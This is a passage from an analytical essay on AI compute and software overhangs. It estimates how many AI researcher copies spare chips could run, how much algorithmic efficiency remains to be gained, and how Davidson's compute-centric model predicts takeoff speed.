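The 100-day example leaves out any computing power a company has beyond one training cluster. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computation for research and development in 2024. The figures were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, producing artificial training data, and models the companies never released.

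These are shares of a year's spending, so a run that lasts a few months can use a larger share of the hardware during that time. If OpenAI's 9.6% had all gone to one 100-day run, that run would have used about 35% of the research chips during those days. If the company also used the other 65%, it could run nearly three times as many copies as on its training cluster alone, but it would have to stop its experiments.

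Developers also need chips to serve customers. The table compares the two uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, and separate Epoch AI spending estimates cover the two Chinese companies and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The 2026 figures come from *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving customers |
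|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% ($4.1 billion) | 40% ($2.7 billion) |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% ($142 million) | 21% ($38 million) |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% ($183 million) | 5% ($9 million) |

If a company splits its hardware evenly between research and serving users, the serving half may already be running a very large number of copies of the old model. Running the new model on all the hardware would only about double the number of copies, if each copy needs as much compute as before. The increase would be larger at Anthropic, and much larger at Z.ai, which does little serving.

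Customers may also use the chips that are freed when training ends. BTW Media reported that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with 220,000 Nvidia processors, and would raise its customers' usage limits as a result. It described the deal as SpaceX's shift from training its own models to renting out infrastructure. Techopedia confirmed that Anthropic planned to run Claude there. The case suggests that a company can switch a training cluster to inference quickly, and that paying customers may be ready to use it. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

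Customer demand doesn't remove the overhang, since a developer could decide that AI researchers are worth more to it than revenue and cut off its customers. That would be expensive, because the revenue helps pay for the chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

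Within the research budget, running more copies leaves less computation for experiments. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research computation in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that a leading company in 2027 would use 5% to 10% of all its computation to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

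There is a good reason to keep the first share well below 100%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI copies do all the research labor and their experiments use the remaining chips. Raising the copies' share of the chips from 10% to 50% makes progress about 1.9 times as fast. Raising it from 10% to 90% allows nine times as many copies, but progress is only 1.25 times as fast as at the start because the experiments have lost most of their chips. The exponents behind these figures are uncertain, but if experiments matter at all, a developer that wants faster research won't use every free chip to run more copies.

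This competition probably makes AI labor grow more gradually too. OpenAI's researchers were already doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured by the value of that use at OpenAI's public prices (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). A laboratory like that adds copies throughout the year instead of waiting for a training run to end.

### More workers, faster workers or better workers

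devrandom argued that a million AGIs could form a "collective superintelligence", Bostrom's term for a system that far surpasses human ability by combining many lesser minds. Identical copies have an advantage over human colleagues: when further training teaches one of them something, the developer can install the change in all the others. In a reply to readers, devrandom suggested doing this about once an hour.

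Some readers doubted that this many copies would be enough. Identical copies may share blind spots, while human groups benefit from diversity. The world also already has eight billion people, so another million human-level minds might have a large economic effect without transforming everything. That objection is fair for the economy as a whole but weaker for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories employ around 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. Even 100,000 competent copies would greatly outnumber them, although adding researchers in parallel brings diminishing returns.

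A developer can also run fewer copies at a higher speed. In principle, a cluster that runs 100,000 copies at 50 tokens per second could run 10,000 at 500. In practice, its total output would fall somewhat, because fewer copies would share each fetch from memory. Specialized chips can help; devrandom cited GroqChip, which could run a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model at 300 tokens per second. Running fewer, faster copies is useful for work that has to be done in sequence, such as a long proof.

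However, a copy that generates tokens quickly doesn't always finish work quickly. At 50 tokens per second, a task that takes a person an hour would take a copy 33 minutes if it needs 100,000 tokens, but more than five and a half hours if it needs a million.

A more capable model can solve problems that weaker ones would never solve, however many copies of them tried. One reader of devrandom's post wondered whether 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together would be as smart as a future GPT-7, and thought the evidence by 2024 suggested they would not be. Reasoning models have since shown that extra computation at run time can improve answers somewhat, but it leaves fewer chips for other copies. An improvement from training doesn't reduce the number of copies if the new model needs no more computation to run than the old one.

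## How large is the software overhang?

Nobody can measure the software overhang directly, because it consists of algorithms that are not yet known or not yet in use. Researchers can measure how much algorithms have already improved, and a few have tried to estimate how much more they could improve.

### Measuring efficiency

Software progress is usually measured by how much less computation is needed to reach a fixed result. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet set a new standard for recognizing objects in photographs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found that by 2019, better algorithms could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training computation, a halving about every 16 months.

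Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) use a more exact version, the *compute-equivalent gain*, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If an old method trains a model with C FLOP and a new method reaches the same performance with only C / f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, a new method that needs a tenth of the computation has a gain of ten. They write the gain as a function of C because it may vary with the size of the training run, such as ten for a small run and a hundred for a large one.

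Gains that developers have already made are no longer part of the overhang, but they show how large it used to be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The software overhang in 2019 was therefore at least 2.8 OOMs for a model of that quality. The training needed fell about 2.5-fold a year, but this rate is very weak evidence of how much overhang remains, because progress can be fast whether the remaining overhang is huge or nearly used up.

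### Chess programs on old computers

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior drew with him. Deep Blue performed the equivalent of about 1.5 trillion instructions per second and Deep Junior about 15 billion, so chess software apparently became 100 times more efficient in six years, slightly more than doubling each year. The comparison is loose, since two short matches don't establish that the machines were equally strong, and much of Deep Blue consisted of special chess chips whose work is hard to express in ordinary instructions.

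Michael Hippke made a more careful comparison in *Measuring hardware overhang* in August 2020. He worked out how well a modern chess program, Stockfish 8, would play with the computing power of older machines. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Stockfish 8 played at 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions. With the power of a Pentium II, a desktop processor from 1997, it still reached about 3,000, compared with Kasparov's rating of about 2,800 at the time. It fell to his level only on a 486, a chip available in 1994. A home computer could therefore have matched the champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program.

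In a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke estimated the overhang at about ten years of hardware progress, or 2 to 3 OOMs. Ten years of Moore's law gives a factor of about 100, the lower end of that range. The estimate is a minimum for the overhang in the 1990s, because someone may yet write a program that plays even better on a 486.

Hippke expected future algorithms to use today's hardware more efficiently by a similar 2 to 3 OOMs. Chess alone is weak evidence for such a large gain. It has fixed rules and a clear result, so a programmer can test any change by having two versions play thousands of games. Some of the improvements, such as more compact ways of storing a board in memory, are of no use outside chess. The experiment also measured the compute needed to run a program, whereas estimates for language models usually concern the compute needed to train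 one.

Even within chess, the size of the overhang depends on the program. Hippke found that neural-network programs lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do. If he had used a neural-network program, he would have estimated a smaller overhang for a 1994 computer.

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that programmers write for the machines of their own day, so some of their progress may consist of learning to use bigger computers and would add little on old ones. The post proposes testing this with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 computer championship and a recent version of Stockfish. Each would play on the hardware of its own time, and a modern program would also play on the old hardware. If the modern program's advantage shrank a great deal on the old hardware, some of what looks like software progress would depend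 on better hardware.

### How fast have language models improved?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate the rate of software progress in language models. A researcher can choose a level of ability, list the models that reached it, and see how quickly the training computation fell. Or the researcher can fit a statistical model that relates ability to computation and release date. Both methods require data on how much computation went into each model, which the leading developers rarely publish. With so few data points, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 244-million-fold in a year.

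The more careful estimates still vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain for pre-training at about threefold a year, with a 95% interval on updated data of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests, gives sixfold a year. Anson Ho, who worked on both, wrote in the Epoch AI essay that his best guess for all of training was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold.

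The highest figures are for catching up, which means matching an ability some model already has. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training computation this takes falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Part of the reason may be *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT and took 3% as much computation to train. But that 33-fold saving leaves out the computation used to train BERT. Distillation reduces the computation needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it can't improve the best model, because there is no better model to copy. The catch-up rate is therefore probably too high for a takeoff, in which the best systems keep improving.

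Many of the gains also come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a typical public model design and dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data reduced the computation needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 15-fold over the six years (about 1.57-fold a year), which is less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two savings. Even so, the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since separate effects for data and design explained 88% of the variation in test scores.

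Most of these datasets are drawn from the same collection of web pages, Common Crawl. Patel and Han point out that there is a limit to how much filtering can improve a fixed collection. If filtering produced much of the past rate of progress, that part of the overhang may be running low, unless artificial data or newly written material can provide further gains.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
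|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models and public data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolation to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing ability | 16- to 60-fold |

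The lowest figure comes from the smallest models. There is experimental evidence that this isn't a coincidence, although the estimates also differ in many other ways.

### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They replaced its modern components one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the components had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Compared with an LSTM, the leading design before the transformer, all the tested changes together cut it 7.9-fold. Even after adding other papers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023.

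To look for the missing gains, Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformers improved faster as computation increased. They needed 7.9 times less computation than LSTMs to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The researchers then extended the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023. At that size, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the computation needed 352-fold. A better balance between parameters and training data reduces it another 3.7-fold, and everything else another 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, which help more in larger training runs, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

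A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's avoidable error is proportional to C^(−a) under the old method and to C^(−b) under the new one, where b is larger. The compute-equivalent gain is then

f(C) = k × C^(1 − a/b)

for some constant k. If a is 0.06 and b is 0.08, the exponent is 0.25, and the gain grows tenfold whenever computation grows ten-thousandfold. Nobody has to invent anything in the meantime. Since developers of notable models were raising their training computation about fourfold a year, a single old invention could look like steady algorithmic progress.

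The measured rate then depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If a developer trains ever larger sparse transformers, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

However, the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. A small error in either exponent would change the estimate of 352 considerably. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they spent on transformers. Ho and colleagues had checked whether the exponents changed over time and judged the effect negligible. But they relied on published models, and newer models usually had both more computation and better algorithms, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Gundlach's team varied the scale on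 purpose, which provides better evidence that scale matters, though not of how much it matters in the largest training runs.

If the gains do depend on scale, the size of the software overhang depends partly on hardware. More chips make some algorithms more valuable and help researchers recognize them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* similarly points out that, with scale-dependent algorithms, the improvement in ability available on a fixed budget can be larger when that budget is larger.

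Two common ways of estimating the overhang err in opposite directions. Past rates of software progress overstate what developers could gain with a fixed stock of chips, because some of the past gains needed more chips. Small experiments understate the gains possible on today's huge clusters, because the best algorithms for those clusters may show no benefit in a small test.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the first of these corrections but thinks it is small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To find the gain at constant computation, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If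 the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold.

The correction reduces a year's progress from 0.52 to 0.40 OOMs, or by about a quarter. Davidson argues that companies probably compare each new model with one only a few months older, so their estimates include little extra growth in computation. That is reasonable for a company's internal figures, but much less reassuring for most public estimates, which compare today's models with designs from 2012 or 2017. Only the companies have the data to check his guess.

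A recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining progress may be an example of software and hardware overhangs being used together. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict text they did not see in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the models' prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

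In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) suggested an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pre-training. When it solved the problem, it could apply all the research accumulated in that time at once, and then quickly use computing power it previously couldn't use. If this is right, the company had built up both hardware and software overhangs and used much of them within months.

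gw offered this as a default explanation to test, not as an established fact, and the published numbers can't settle it. Better algorithms and more computation both reduce the error. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the data cover only pre-training, that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period, and that the set of test text is small. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real.

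### Would faster matrix multiplication help?

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers called matrices. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which Andreas Maier covered in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The result includes both a better algorithm and a limit on how much better any algorithm of its kind could be.

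The method students learn for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n^3 FLOP. The new method takes FLOP proportional to n^2.25. If the constants of proportionality were equal, the new method would take n^0.75 times fewer FLOP. The matrices in large language models often have around 10,000 rows or columns, and 10,000^0.75 is 1,000, so this one discovery would increase software efficiency by three OOMs.

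But an exponent describes how the cost grows for very large matrices and leaves out the constant. Suppose the new method takes K × n^2.25 FLOP. It is cheaper only when

n^0.75 > K / 2

If K is 2,000, the methods need the same amount of computation at n = 10,000, so a developer gains nothing at that size. If K is two million, n must exceed 100 million for a developer to gain anything. A matrix of that size would have 10^16 entries, thousands of times the number of parameters in the largest known language models.

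Earlier record-setting methods had such enormous constants that nobody uses them. The main practical alternative to the school method is still Volker Strassen's, published in 1969. It divides each matrix into four blocks and combines them with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it three times saves a third of the multiplications, but it adds many additions, moves more data through memory and increases rounding errors. Those errors are a nuisance in training, where chips already use low-precision numbers to save time. AI chips also have circuits designed for the school method. Unless the new algorithm, or some later version of it, has an unusually small constant, it will save nothing at the matrix sizes used in training.

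It is an extreme example of scale-dependence, since the advantage appears only above a certain size and then grows without limit. The proof also shows that no method can have a lower exponent, so there is a known ceiling on these savings for very large matrices. Developers can partly avoid that ceiling by multiplying fewer numbers, as they do in sparse models.

There is another limit, which applies to any improvement in one part of training. If the costs of two necessary steps add up, Cunningham and colleagues point out, overall efficiency A follows

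1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps. Suppose matrix multiplication accounts for 90% of the cost of training. Even if it became free, the other 10% would remain, and the total saving would be tenfold. Some steps also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can at most become twice as fast.

### How far away are the limits?

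In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made the most detailed estimate of the remaining software overhang, in Forethought's study of a software intelligence explosion. They asked how much more efficient training could become after developers build an AI that can do all the work of AI research. They first compared that system with a human, then asked how much better than a human a learner could be.

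Davidson and Houlden put the computation in a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP per second for some 30 years. They assume that the AI would take 10^28 FLOP to train and would then do as much expert work per unit of computation as a person does. On these assumptions, the AI's training is 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) less efficient than human learning. They call this a toy calculation and widen the estimate to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude, since nobody knows how much computation such an AI will need or how much a brain performs.

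The next step, which relies much more on guesswork, is to list seven reasons why human learning falls short of what is possible and give each a range.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain's number of connections | 10 to 100,000 | Extrapolation from language models |
| A larger share of relevant learning | 3 to 10 | Rough estimate of study time |
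| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 | Guess |
| No biological limits on the design | 3 to 100 | Guess |
| The best of human variation, and more of the same | 3 to 10 | Guess from differences between people |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | Guess |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 | Guess |

The low figures multiply to about 7,000, or nearly 4 OOMs. The high figures multiply to 9 × 10^13, or about 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and that some of the gains might overlap, so they reduced it to 10. That reduction is a judgment too, and no calculation supports 10 over 9 or 12. Adding the gap between the AI and human learning gives

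(2 to 6) + (4 to 10) = 6 to 16 OOMs

Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they describe this as 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. How quickly AI researchers could achieve it is a separate question. They add 3 OOMs if the starting point is before such an AI exists, which makes the range 9 to 19 OOMs.

Davidson and Houlden use OOMs here to measure how much better the results from a fixed amount of training compute could get. They don't mean that a developer could reduce a 10^28 FLOP training run by 16 OOMs, the top of the range, and get the same result. That would leave 10^12 FLOP, which a modern phone can perform in about a second, and nobody expects that to be enough to train an expert AI researcher. They mean that a developer who still used 10^28 FLOP might get a model as capable as one that would have needed up to 10^44 FLOP with the earlier methods.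 No one has trained a model on anything near that scale, so it is unclear what such a model could do.

The first row of the table has the widest range. A brain has perhaps 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, and receives about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years if it takes in one per second. Under the 2022 rule for language models, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, the brain is far too large for the amount of data it receives, and a smaller brain with more experience could do equally well. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher who has worked on scaling laws, did the calculation properly and found a possible saving of 4.5 OOMs.

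James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this step. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the step implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. His doubt seems justified, because the rule comes from one kind of neural network predicting text, and a synapse may not be equivalent to a parameter, or a second of experience to a token.

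Yet removing the row barely changes the final range. The other six rows multiply to about 3 to 9 OOMs, and adding the 2 to 6 for human learning gives 5 to 15. The high end stays close to 16 because Davidson and Houlden had already reduced it by 4 OOMs.

Past gains support only the lower part of the range, and only indirectly. Davidson and Houlden cite a gain of 2 OOMs in three years for training GPT-2, and know of no example that is much larger. The 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 is less than 3 OOMs, and it was for a model that was small even when it was new. On a log scale, 6 more OOMs would be about twice that gain, and 16 would be more than five times it. Large gains remain plausible because people learn from far less data than language models do, but the evidence for 6 OOMs is much stronger than for 16.

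## How fast could spare chips and money be put into training?

A company that wants a bigger training run can buy or rent chips that already exist, whereas better algorithms must first be discovered. If its largest run so far has used only a small share of the world's chips, it can scale up very quickly until supply runs short. Davidson built this possibility into his Full Takeoff Model, the economic simulation behind his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

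In the model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means organizations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made it a priority. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that paid for labor, so AI at the starting point could add roughly $10 trillion a year.

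### How much better does AI have to get?

Davidson called the distance between the two points the *effective FLOP gap*. It is the effective compute needed to train AGI, divided by the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 20% of the tasks. His best guess was that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and training the weaker AI would take 10^32, a gap of 4 OOMs. He thought anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs was plausible.

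The evidence for these numbers is thin. OpenAI used about 300 times as much computation to train GPT-3 as to train GPT-2. After comparing what the two models could do, Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would be about 5 OOMs. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points if the trend continued, which seems more than enough. A model with ten times as many parameters takes about 100 times as much computation to train, so this suggests 2 OOMs. But no human has a brain ten times larger than another's, and Davidson called the extrapolation heroic.

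The gap also depends on what kind of training the hardest jobs require. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from ten-second exercises but can learn the rest only from month-long ones, the gap is more than 5 OOMs. But automating a fifth of someone's job is often impractical, because the parts depend on one another. An AI good enough to take over a fifth of all work without much reorganization might therefore be almost good enough to take over the rest. Four OOMs is a compromise between these arguments, none of which is strong.

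### The unused share of the world's chips

The overhang enters the model through spending on the largest training run, which Davidson split into two factors:

spending on the largest run = world spending on chips × share of the world's chips in that run

World spending on chips can grow only as fast as factories can make them. The share of chips used for training can grow much faster, because the chips already exist and a developer only has to outbid their other users.

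To estimate how much larger training runs could get, Davidson used figures from Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. Lohn estimated that the world's separate graphics chips could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP running continuously for a year, or about 2 × 10^29 with weaker processors such as those in phones included. Davidson thought a single run could realistically use 10% of a year's total, for example by taking 30% of the world's computing power for four months. That put the ceiling between 2 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest publicly known run in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, so training runs could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, or 3 to 4 OOMs.

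He expected most of this room to disappear before takeoff began. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he guessed that spending on the largest run would rise 400-fold by 2030, from about $10 million to $4 billion, while the world's stock of suitable chips grew only fivefold. The largest run's share of those chips would then rise 80-fold, which would use up about 2 orders of magnitude and leave 1 to 2.

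From 2012 to 2018, the share of AI chips used in the largest training run grew about tenfold every 18 months. Davidson expected slower growth after that because it is hard to make large numbers of chips work together on one model. He guessed that the share would grow about threefold a year, or tenfold every two years, until it reached the cap. But in his calculations he used a growth rate of about 75%, which compounds to a little over a doubling each year. Using up the remaining 1 to 2 OOMs would take two to four years at the faster rate and three to six at the slower one.

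He also described a much more sudden case, in which one company makes a deal with Nvidia, or with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, to buy most of its output for a year. The buyer could then train a model with 100 times more computation than anyone had used before. If the effective FLOP gap is 2 OOMs or less, that purchase alone would be enough to cross it.

### Eight years without help from AI

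Davidson assumed that investment would speed up once governments and large companies understood how valuable advanced AI would be. He called this moment "wake-up" and guessed that it would come when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. He then estimated how fast each source of growth would increase the size of the largest training run after wake-up, assuming that people did all the research.

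| Source of growth | Growth rate after wake-up | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 75%, until the cap | 0.33 |
| World spending on chips | 22% | 0.10 |
| FLOP per dollar | About 23%, slowly rising | 0.10 |
| Software efficiency | 31% | 0.13 |

Davidson's figure for growth in world spending is a guess at how fast the chip industry could expand at full effort. A chip factory takes two to five years to build. TSMC's revenue had been growing at 14% to 29% a year, and countries in the Second World War had mostly increased their munitions production by 20% to 45% a year. Davidson settled on 22% a year, which would double spending about every three years.

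He modeled FLOP per dollar and software with a standard economic model in which each doubling of cumulative research produces a fixed number of doublings in efficiency. He estimated about 5 doublings for hardware and 1.25 for software. Hardware research therefore looks very productive, but extra money takes a long time to have an effect. If annual spending on hardware research suddenly starts to grow at 17% instead of 5%, the growth rate of cumulative spending passes 10% only after about eight years, because the total includes decades of earlier work. A takeoff shorter than that would be over before extra human research had made chips much cheaper.

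Together, the four sources add about 0.7 OOMs a year at first. Once the share reaches its cap, the other three supply about 0.4, allowing for some speedup in hardware. If the gap is 4 OOMs and the growing share covers 1 of them, the remaining time is

3 OOMs / 0.4 OOMs per year ≈ 8 years

With a gap of only 2 OOMs, the same calculation gives two to three years. Halving the gap from 4 OOMs cuts the time by about two-thirds because the spare chips cover 1 OOM in both cases, leaving 1 OOM instead of 3.

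### When AI does part of the research

The full simulation includes delays that the simple calculation leaves out, and they lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. It also includes AI's help with software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy, which shortens takeoff to about five years.

Suppose AI automates half the tasks in a research project. The human researchers can put all their time into the other half, so they do twice as much of it. If a very large number of AIs also do far more of the automated half than people ever did, the project gains more, but the human half eventually holds it back. On Davidson's assumptions, automating a fraction x of the tasks multiplies the rate of research by somewhere between

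1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3

This is between 1.25 and about 2 for 20% of the tasks, between 2 and 8 for half, and between 4 and 64 for 75%. The exponent of 3 represents how much the remaining human tasks slow down the whole, and Davidson based it on evidence he considered only weakly relevant. He also assumed that some work always needs physical equipment, or computing power for experiments, so research never speeds up without limit.

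A simpler version shows why this shortens takeoff by the amount it does. Let u be the fraction of tasks that people still do, and suppose that u falls at a constant speed of 1 if AI doesn't help. Going from 80% to zero then takes 0.8 units of time. If AI's help raises the speed to 1/u, the time is the integral of u from 0 to 0.8:

0.8² / 2 = 0.32

That is 2.5 times shorter, about the same reduction as in Davidson's simulations. Much of the reduction comes at the end, when people do very few of the tasks and progress is fastest.

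These results all use a single best guess for each input. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible. He threw out draws that implied AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which removed many of the large gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. In many draws, AI research was also easier to automate than other work, so AI was already speeding up research a good deal when takeoff began. The median takeoff time fell to about three years.

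| Median computation to train AGI, with 2020 algorithms | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^36 FLOP | 0.8 years | 2.9 years | 12.5 years |
| 10^31 FLOP | 0.5 years | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |

The table covers only simulations in which full automation arrives by 2100. In the slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson reached a similar median with a much simpler calculation, dividing a gap of 3.5 OOMs by a speed of 1.3 OOMs a year to get about three years. Aggressive inputs (1 OOM at 2 OOMs a year) gave six months, and conservative ones (8 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year) gave 16 years. The more complex full model therefore does little to narrow the estimate, since most of the uncertainty comes from the size of the gap and the speed of crossing it.

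### Why easier AGI means a faster takeoff

In the model, the less computation AGI requires, the faster takeoff is likely to be. The overhang is one of two reasons for this.

Suppose the largest training run so far has used 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, the resulting AI cannot yet do 20% of tasks, and AGI needs 10^30 FLOP. The gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI must then be less than 3 orders of magnitude, because reaching 20% takes more than 10^27 FLOP. If developers are also using only a small part of the world's chips and could use 2 orders of magnitude more, they can cross most of the gap by buying more chips.

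If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP, the gap could be much larger, and developers will probably need many years to reach the start of takeoff. During those years they will keep raising their share of the world's chips, so they will have little room to raise it further once takeoff begins. They will then have to wait for new factories and better algorithms.

Davidson adjusted the model's results for things it leaves out, such as delays in using new AI and the chance of a sudden breakthrough. He then put the probability of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25% with a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP and about 40% with 10^31 FLOP. His probabilities for a takeoff shorter than three years were about 50% and 70%, respectively.

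The same reasoning implies that developers could remove the danger of a sudden scale-up by raising their spending before takeoff. Davidson noticed this but didn't recommend it, because higher spending might also bring AGI years closer and leave less time for safety research. Riché later used the model to test the idea.

### What has happened since the forecast?

Spending on the largest runs rose much faster than Davidson expected. If it had grown steadily from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, it would have been about $80 million in early 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train, five times as much. The estimates for PaLM and GPT-4.5 may count costs differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

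Total spending has grown even more. When Davidson wrote the report, he estimated the whole market for AI chips at about $20 billion a year. Anthropic alone now spends at about twice that rate on computation and infrastructure, although much of that money pays for buildings, electricity and rent. If wake-up means large investors taking advanced AI seriously, it has clearly happened.

The supply of chips has also grown faster than Davidson assumed. His rates for world spending and FLOP per dollar combine to about a 1.6-fold increase in computing power each year, well below the 2.6-fold rise that Li reported. This may be partly because manufacturers switched from other products to AI chips. Davidson had considered this and thought it couldn't last, because such growth must slow once AI chips make up most of the industry's output. After that, the time it takes to build factories would matter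 much more.

Electricity may be a tighter limit for a single training run. If each of the 220,000 processors in SpaceX's Colossus 1 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the site needs around 300 megawatts. A cluster ten times as large would need 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. A developer can spread that demand by training across several sites, but it then has to move a great deal of data between them. The model includes none of this directly, and Davidson said in a reply to readers' questions that energy and chip costs enter it only through the trend in FLOP per dollar.

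Other people have since rerun the model with more recent growth rates and the assumption that AI in 2024 could already do a few percent of AI research. It then predicts full automation around 2030, about a decade earlier than before.

### How much of the room is left?

No published count shows exactly what share of the world's computing power the largest run uses today, but two rough calculations are possible.

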